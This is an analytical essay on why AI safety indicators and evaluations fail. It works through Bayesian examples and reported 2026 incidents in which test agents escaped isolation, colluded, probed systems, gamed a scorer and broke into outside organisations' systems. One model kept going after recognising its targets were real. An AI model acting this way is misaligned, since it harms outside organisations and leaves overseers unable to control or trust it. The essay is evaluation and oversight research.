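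If the generalisation is true, the test missed the property, which happens 10 per cent of the time. If it is false, a dangerous model tests clean half the time (half of 10 per cent plus half of 90 per cent). The probability that the generalisation is true is now

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.17

A worse test might flag only 60 per cent of models with the property, and 40 per cent of those without it. A clean result would occur 40 per cent of the time if the generalisation is true and 50 per cent of the time if it is false. That result would lower the probability that the generalisation is true only to 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44 per cent. If this test flagged only 10 per cent of models without the property, the probability would fall to about 38 per cent.

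The calculation also shows where the fault probably lies.

| Explanation of the clean result | Test with rates of 90% and 10% | Test with rates of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation true, test missed the property | 17% | 44% |
| Generalisation false, test missed the property | 8% | 22% |
| Generalisation false, model lacked the property | 75% | 33% |

An indicator's failure is evidence against the hypothesis only to the extent that the measurement is known to be reliable. With the better test, the odds are 3 to 1 that the measurement was right and the hypothesis is false, but with the worse one, they are 2 to 1 that the measurement was wrong.

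People can learn after the event how good the test was. If everyone assumed that it caught 90 per cent of cases, and a later positive control shows that it catches only 60 per cent, they should regain much of their confidence in the generalisation.

A clean result is also weaker evidence against a generalisation that allows exceptions. If the generalisation is that 80 per cent of dangerous models have the property, rather than all of them, one clean result from the better test lowers its probability to 34 per cent instead of 17.

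### Which models broke in, and what testers had claimed about them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its records and found that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. The earliest case was in April.

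According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack.

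An indicator has failed only if someone had used it to support a claim that the break-ins contradict. OpenAI never released the internal model most responsible for them. Developers publish their main safety results in system cards when they release a model, so no system card made a claim about this one. The problem for this model was therefore a gap in coverage, not a failed indicator.

Sol did have a system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which came out on 9 July, two days before agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. It describes Sol and a smaller model as "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. After the incident, OpenAI concluded in its technical report that agents working together could successfully attack hardened production environments.

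The events don't contradict the claim about Sol, although the two statements together make the indicator look refuted. Agents running the internal model had found the way in. One Sol agent repeated a step that others had already worked out, and the system denied its attempts to go much further. Other Sol agents copied some private data. The events don't show what Sol could have done alone. Researchers could test that by giving Sol agents an isolated copy of the target, without the other model's discoveries. "Hardened" may also mean different things in the two documents, since the tests used browsers and other widely installed software, while Hugging Face runs an online service.

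In June, METR had drawn a conclusion that could more easily be wrong. It called it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. One of its reasons was that OpenAI extensively monitored its internal use of models. The conclusion relies on the generalisation that a developer that catches mild misbehaviour will also catch severe misbehaviour.

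OpenAI didn't catch the attack in time. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Strictly speaking, METR's claim still holds, because it concerned tendencies that a model might hide, and these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of model reasoning on these tests. The generalisation can hold only where someone is monitoring the model, and here that condition wasn't met.

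OpenAI reports that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour in past records, and the late-August system may also have benefited from that knowledge. A fairer positive control would stage different kinds of incident that the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

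### The Anthropic models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had told all three models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them with access. The models assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

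Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before release included two benchmarks of its ability to find new vulnerabilities. Scores on these wouldn't have predicted the incidents, because the models used only basic techniques. The missing information was whether a model stops when it learns that its target is real. Anthropic's account cites no earlier test of this, so the incidents also point to a gap in what the tests covered.

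Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 520 runs would include no break-ins about 98 per cent of the time. An ordinary test before release could therefore have been sound and still have shown none.

The three models behaved differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the targets were real, and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its planned action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

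Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that it wasn't a controlled comparison. The newest model stopped in its only run, but a model that stops just one time in 20 could have done the same. A model that stops about half the time would continue in all four runs about 6 per cent of the time. Those four runs also weren't independent, because they used the same scenario, and the other models faced different scenarios.

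Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. False information about the internet clearly played a large part. Anthropic also writes that when models recognised a system as real and kept going, they did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account gives this reason for only two of Opus 4.7's four runs.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the scenarios on imitation systems, with the original instructions in some runs and accurate ones in others. In the accurate version, they would tell the model that the internet is live and specify which systems it may attack. The operational explanation would gain support if the intrusions then nearly vanished, but if they continued, the model's own tendencies would be the better explanation.

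Mythos 5 apparently acted worse in the real world because it thought it was in a test. A developer therefore needs to know how often a model mistakes real situations for tests, as well as how often it recognises tests.

### Looking for the cause of the OpenAI attack

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such serious incidents. They would ask what conditions the incident occurred under, which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. These questions overlap with the list of faults, and OpenAI has published partial answers to several of them.

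After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task, to see whether the setting mattered. When it added the instructions and software that customers' models normally run with, the rate of break-ins could fall to less than 1 per cent of its former level. This supports the view that good behaviour in the product depended on conditions missing from the hacking tests. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "could fall" may describe its best result. It also changed the instructions and software together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

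A hundredfold fall might not have been enough either. If there had been seven agents instead of 700, one might still have found a way in and told the others. Any indicator that counts how often a single agent misbehaves leaves out this kind of cooperation. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

The tasks were also unusually difficult. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Researchers could next remove the impossible tasks and measure how much the misbehaviour decreases. They would have to vary reasoning time separately, because the agents most involved also tended to be those that OpenAI had allowed to reason for longest.

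The model had probably also adapted to being scored. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that had shaped it and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on. In some cases training had rewarded the behaviour, because the automatic scorer checked only whether the agent had completed the task. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the attack. The increases during training don't prove that it did. Retraining the model without rewarding the cheating and running the same test again would be a stronger check.

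The investigators disagree about what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer honestly, but OpenAI's version made no such check. OpenAI also acknowledges that the agents made this mistake, so the two accounts may differ mainly in emphasis. The difference still affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

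METR's account also depends on a measurement of uncertain quality. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The total number of messages is probably accurate, but the classification of those messages by purpose, which supports the conclusion about motive, is more doubtful.

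### Earlier results that pointed the right way

Several results from before the attack now look like warnings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the kind of model that the system cards left out. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists the assessment among its work from March to June, so METR wrote it without knowing about the attack.

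The July agents fit the description only partly, because OpenAI had started their runs itself. A statement that something is plausible is also hard to disprove, and nobody would have counted a summer without incident against METR. The report examined the right models and the right kind of danger, but its success is weak evidence that METR can predict when such an event will happen.

A result in Sol's system card resembles the attack more closely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Sol an impossible task. Sol ran code on an outside service using login details it had found or received, and set off a security alert. OpenAI also reported that when employees used Sol for programming, it went beyond what they intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case it copied stored login details to another machine without permission.

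It is easy now to pick out these results and forget AISI's, which was on the same card. Someone reading the card on 9 July would also have learned that Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of AISI's hacking tests, down from 15 per cent for GPT-5.5. That suggested improvement, while the unusually frequent cheating in METR's tests suggested the opposite.

Checking how people interpreted the results at the time helps guard against hindsight. Before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* contrasted METR's reassurance with Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The article raised the concern that the model might be hiding its awareness. In July the agents discussed their plans freely, so even a sceptical reading of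 the published results had focused on a different danger. One of METR's investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident", which suggests that the investigator had not expected it.

OpenAI's response to its internal alerts is harder to excuse. An internal team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in the same kind of hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others.

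To judge that decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts were false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such alerts precede 90 per cent of break-ins but also occur in 45 per cent of harmless tests. The likelihood ratio is then 2. If one test in 1,000 leads to a break-in, an alert raises the probability to about one in 500, and stopping at every alert would seem excessive.

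However, this alert was probably stronger evidence than that. Responders had already established that the agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had approved. That was already misbehaviour, so they didn't need a generalisation linking it to some other danger. The measurement worked, and the failure was in deciding how to respond. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its public summary that they should have.

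### Alarms that no harm follows

An indicator can also fail by raising an alarm when the system is safe, and the same faults can be responsible. The judge may have flagged harmless responses, the generalisation may be false, or the danger may depend on conditions that never arose, such as somebody trying to misuse the model. An alarm may also be right even if no harm follows. If testers give a model a 20 per cent chance of causing harm, four out of five such models should cause none, so a year without harm from one model doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

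Precautions make a quiet year still harder to interpret. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80 per cent chance of causing visible harm within a year, and an acceptable model causes none. Someone who starts out thinking the model is 50 per cent likely to be dangerous should lower that to about 17 per cent after a quiet year. Now suppose the alarm led the company to add safeguards that prevent nine such harms in ten. A dangerous model would then have only an 8 per cent chance of causing visible harm, so a quiet year should lower the probability of danger only from 50 to about 48 per cent.

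If OpenAI's staff had stopped the test on 27 June and run no more like it, the July break-in at Hugging Face might not have happened. People at OpenAI could then have remembered the alert as a false alarm that had stopped their tests needlessly.

We can learn whether a precaution prevented harm partly by examining what it stopped. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as earlier ones did. OpenAI accepts that the safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users, so some of the blocked activity may have been legitimate, and the figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. It would be better evidence if people investigated a sample of blocked requests to find out what the senders were trying to do.

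Researchers can also compare cases with and without the precaution. If two models get similar scores but only one has safeguards, more harm from the model without them would suggest that the alarm was justified. The companies and users may differ in other ways, so a test on isolated systems gives a cleaner comparison. OpenAI ran such a test with its normal instructions and software, and the results suggest that precautions partly explain Sol's better conduct in ordinary use.

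A fall in reported misbehaviour is ambiguous for another reason. The number of cases that a company reports depends on how many occur and what share it detects:

expected reports = cases × share detected

If reports fall from 100 to 20, the model may be misbehaving a fifth as often, or the company may be detecting a fifth as large a share of the cases. METR wrote in June that much less visible misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR also considered visible misbehaviour reassuring, so it can sound as if no result could count against its position. A positive control would make the position testable. Testers could plant 50 cases of misbehaviour among the company's records without telling the people who run the monitors. If the monitors still found as large a share as before, the fall in reports would probably be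 real, at least for misbehaviour like the planted cases.

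## What must be published with an indicator

Outsiders can investigate why an indicator failed only if the developer has published enough information to check it. They need to know whether the number describes the model accurately, whether it is evidence about harm, and whether that evidence is strong enough to justify a decision. Most proposals for better reporting focus on the number's accuracy.

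### The count missing from Claude 2's model card

As Kaur points out, Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 requests drew a bad response, but not how many of the five responses to each request were bad. The total number of bad responses could be from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24 to 1.22 per cent. About half of the responses to one request were bad, which means two or three of the five, so the range narrows to 5 to 18, or 0.30 to 1.10 per cent.

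The highest possible rate is still more than three times the lowest, and publishing one more whole number would have let readers calculate the actual rate. The 4 in 328 also depends on the choice to take five responses per request. If Anthropic had taken 20, more requests would probably have drawn at least one bad response, and the same model would have looked worse.

OpenAI's March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 is more useful in this respect because its forecasts concern individual answers, so OpenAI could later compare the forecasts with what happened in use. Readers would still need the grader's error rates to interpret them, because wrongly flagged answers could account for much of a low rate.

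A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if the model did not deliberately underperform. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers this problem. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Anthropic checked for such underperformance as part of a 24-hour review before employees began using the model.

### What the proposals cover

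Kaur offers a template with 22 fields for red-team tests that found no harm. A developer would complete it once for each model and each category of harm.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that teams comparing hit rates define what they are measuring, compare only comparable quantities, check that complying with each request would be harmful, and report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. They found that published definitions of the hit rate were often ambiguous and that the code released with studies often left out the calculation. Readers usually can't fix such problems afterwards unless the team kept very detailed records.

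*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It sets out 28 criteria, developed after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and non-profits. The criteria cover only how well a developer reports a test, so a badly flawed test can satisfy all of them if the report gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

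The European Union's voluntary code of practice, by contrast, requires signatories to report to a regulator. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, companies that sign must send the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market, describing how they identified, analysed and reduced the risks. Sending this report doesn't in itself give the public anything to check. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission can begin enforcing the underlying law.

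The table compares the three lists that are meant for published results.

| What readers need | Kaur's template | Recommendations for hit rates | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is the number right?* | | | |
| Attempts, successes and unit of analysis | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Rule for combining attempts | In part | Yes | In part |
| Judge's errors | No | Yes, for each system | In part |
| Repeatability | No | No | In part |
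| Interval | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive control | Yes | No | No |
| *Is it evidence about harm?* | | | |
| Hypothesis in words | In part | In part | In part |
| Conditions under which it should hold | In part | In part | In part |
| Past predictions and their outcomes | No | No | No |
| Result that would count against it | No | No | In part |
| *Is the evidence strong enough to act on?* | | | |
| Threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
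| Prior odds and cost of each error | Yes | No | No |

A developer that combined all three lists would answer the first question well, but using only one would leave gaps. For instance, Kaur's template has no field for the judge's errors, even though Kaur recognises that a stricter judge can raise the observed harm rate. Testing a positive control partly makes up for this because its detection rate already reflects the judge's mistakes, but the judge may make different mistakes on the model under test.

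### What developers have reported

Kaur made a preliminary review of nine developer documents, from the GPT-4 report of 2023 to the Claude 4 card of May 2025. Only one result in them came with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the results of similar trials were correlated, which readers need to know to work out how much independent evidence there was. The review doesn't cover any card from 2026, and Kaur plans to publish a full audit separately.

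Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria that applied, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting 16. On their best-documented tests, Claude 4's report met 11 of 23 criteria and Gemini's met 5 of 19. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, though they graded most tests independently and invited the companies to dispute the results. They had also chosen some of the most detailed reports available, so the average report was probably worse.

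One of their examples shows how a missing detail can hide a model's improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, using an easier version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio recommends asking for every correct answer, and on that version o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been unable to register further improvement. OpenAI hadn't ignored SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after o3's report came out. OpenAI stated which version it had used, but readers couldn't know how much the choice mattered.

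### The neglected hypothesis

STREAM comes closest to requiring developers to explain why a test result should matter for harm. They have to describe who might misuse the model and how, and explain why the test suitably measures the ability that person would need. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented report based on the assumption that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many novices. That assumption is a causal hypothesis, stated plainly enough to test.

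Under the standard, developers should also state what would prove their conclusions wrong. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded gave concrete conditions of this kind. Even if they had, the conditions would mostly have concerned what the model can do. A company might, for example, promise to withdraw its claim if the model scored above 60 per cent on a harder test. Such a score would expose a mistake about the model's knowledge, but not about whether that knowledge helps novices in a laboratory.

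To test the hypothesis, a condition would have to mention the novices. For example, a company could predict that its model will raise novices' success rate at the core laboratory tasks by at least 15 percentage points, the difference METR considers relevant to policy. If a trial large enough to detect that difference found a much smaller one, the company would have to give up the hypothesis or explain what was special about the trial.

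None of the three lists requires a record of past predictions and how they turned out. STREAM has a criterion for predictions, but it concerns how well future models will perform. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT show that a company can keep such a record, although they predict flagged answers rather than harm. The record is most informative when rival explanations predict different results, which was not the case for Farr's law in 1854.

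### Thresholds for a decision

Kaur shows how to calculate the strength of evidence that a decision requires. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would be L times as costly as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release is then the better choice only if the odds of danger after the test are at most 1/L. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than

threshold = 1 / (L × prior odds)

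If L is 100 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, the threshold is 0.09, so a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 0.07 would be enough. With even prior odds, the threshold would be 0.01 and the same result would be far too weak. Readers who know the test result but not L and the prior odds can't tell whether the company's decision followed from its evidence.

Companies mostly describe how they make such decisions in separate policies called frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria. They work for SaferAI, which also helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework. They looked for two kinds of measure used in other dangerous industries. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how much risk there is, and a key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well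 the safeguards work. A framework should pair them, so that when the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds on risk indicators. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was more specific, requiring a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10 per cent for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse.

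Vague thresholds are hard to enforce. California's law SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it would be difficult to prove that a company had ignored a threshold such as "meaningful uplift". Companies can also remove precise thresholds when they become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific limits, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking tests.

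Stelling and colleagues suggest a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent as an example of a good safeguard threshold. A company using this threshold would also have to publish how many attempts it allowed at each request, because that affects whether a model meets the limit, and explain why 1 per cent is low enough. No company scored above 50 per cent for showing that its paired thresholds keep the risk at a level it accepts.

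Other industries can state their limits in terms of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies usually set limits on what a model can do and treat ability as a stand-in for risk. These limits therefore assume a generalisation linking ability to risk, which readers can easily overlook.

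Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so a company would get no credit for good thresholds in its internal documents or system cards. They also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### Objections to publishing so much

Publishing the details of a dangerous-capability test could help the people it is meant to guard against. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers leave out sensitive details if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees them and vouches for them in the report. Most of what readers need isn't sensitive, because a count of failed attacks or a statement of the hypothesis teaches an attacker very little. A list of the attacks that the judge usually misses would be more useful to an attacker, so it should go to the independent body instead of being published.

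Two proposals would give outsiders more than a summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that independent auditors check companies' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, so they can follow up on concerns, and that companies publish how they plan to respond. Either arrangement would let an evaluator check the sensitive figures, but the public would have to trust that evaluator. A statement that an auditor "reviewed" a test is of little use unless it specifies which figures the auditor saw and whether the auditor agreed with them.

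Publishing test questions can also spoil them, because developers may train on them, even by accident. Reed and colleagues answer that publishing a single example question would show readers what the test is like while the rest stay private. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep separate sets of questions under controlled access. This also helps when the developer wrote the original test and so already knows its questions.

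A company should publish its guess at the prior odds that a new model is dangerous, so that other people can dispute it. This risks false precision, because nobody knows the odds and a guess can look like a measurement once it appears in a table. The company should therefore label the guess as a judgement and show whether its decision would change under other reasonable guesses. A company that releases a model has already acted as if the odds were low enough. Suppose it considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as a delay, and releases one after a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 0.77. If the decision was consistent, the company must have put the chance of danger below about 1.3 per cent before the test.

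### An example record

The record below is for an invented model and an invented test that found no harm. Five attackers in turn tried to get the model to write working malware for stealing money. The last column separates measurements from judgements.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 5 campaigns, 0 successes | Count |
| Unit | One campaign of up to 100 prompts by a new attacker, with nothing carried over | Fixed before the test |
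| Combining rule | A campaign succeeds if the judge flags any response as working malicious software | Fixed before the test |
| Judge's errors | Missed 5 of 50 harmful responses from the positive control; flagged 2 of 200 harmless responses from the tested model | Measurement |
| Repeatability | A second judge reached the same verdict on all 5 campaigns | Measurement |
| 95% upper bound | 45% of campaigns | Calculation |
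| Positive control | 12 of 20 campaigns succeeded against a copy trained to comply (60%, interval 36–81%) | Measurement |
| Acceptable models | 4 of 20 campaigns succeeded (20%, interval 6–44%) | Measurement |
| Hypothesis | Some would-be thieves can't write such software, and will use it if a model writes it for them | Judgement |
| Conditions | The company monitors use, nobody outside can retrain the model, and no rival model gives the same help | Judgement |
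| Past predictions | At most 2 confirmed thefts within six months of release for each of three earlier models that passed; observed 0, 1 and 6 | Count |
| Would count against the hypothesis | Models that fail this test lead to no more confirmed thefts than models that pass, under the same conditions | Fixed before the test |
| Confidence in the generalisation | 80% | Judgement |
| Prior odds of danger | 1 to 9 | Judgement |
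| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | 100 times that of delaying an acceptable one | Judgement |
| Threshold | Likelihood ratio of 0.09 or less | Calculation |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.03 if the generalisation is certain, 0.14 at 80% confidence | Calculation |
| Decision | Threshold not met; delay release | Follows from the entries above |

The judge's misses have to come from the positive control because the tested model produced no harmful responses to miss.

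If the generalisation is true, all five campaigns would fail against a dangerous model with probability 0.4⁵, or 0.010, and against an acceptable one with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328. The ratio is 0.03, which meets the threshold. If the generalisation is false, and half of each group resists attack as well as the acceptable models did, the probability is 0.169 for both. Weighting the two cases at 80 and 20 per cent gives 0.042 for a dangerous model and 0.296 for an acceptable one. The ratio is then 0.14, which does not meet the threshold, so a company that left out its doubt about the generalisation would have released a model that it should have held back.

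Running more campaigns couldn't change the decision, because at 80 per cent confidence in the generalisation even a perfect test has a ratio of 0.2 / 1.8, or 0.11, which is above the threshold. With the five campaigns already run, the company would need to be about 89 per cent confident to get below the threshold. It could start by finding out why six thefts followed the release of a model that had passed.
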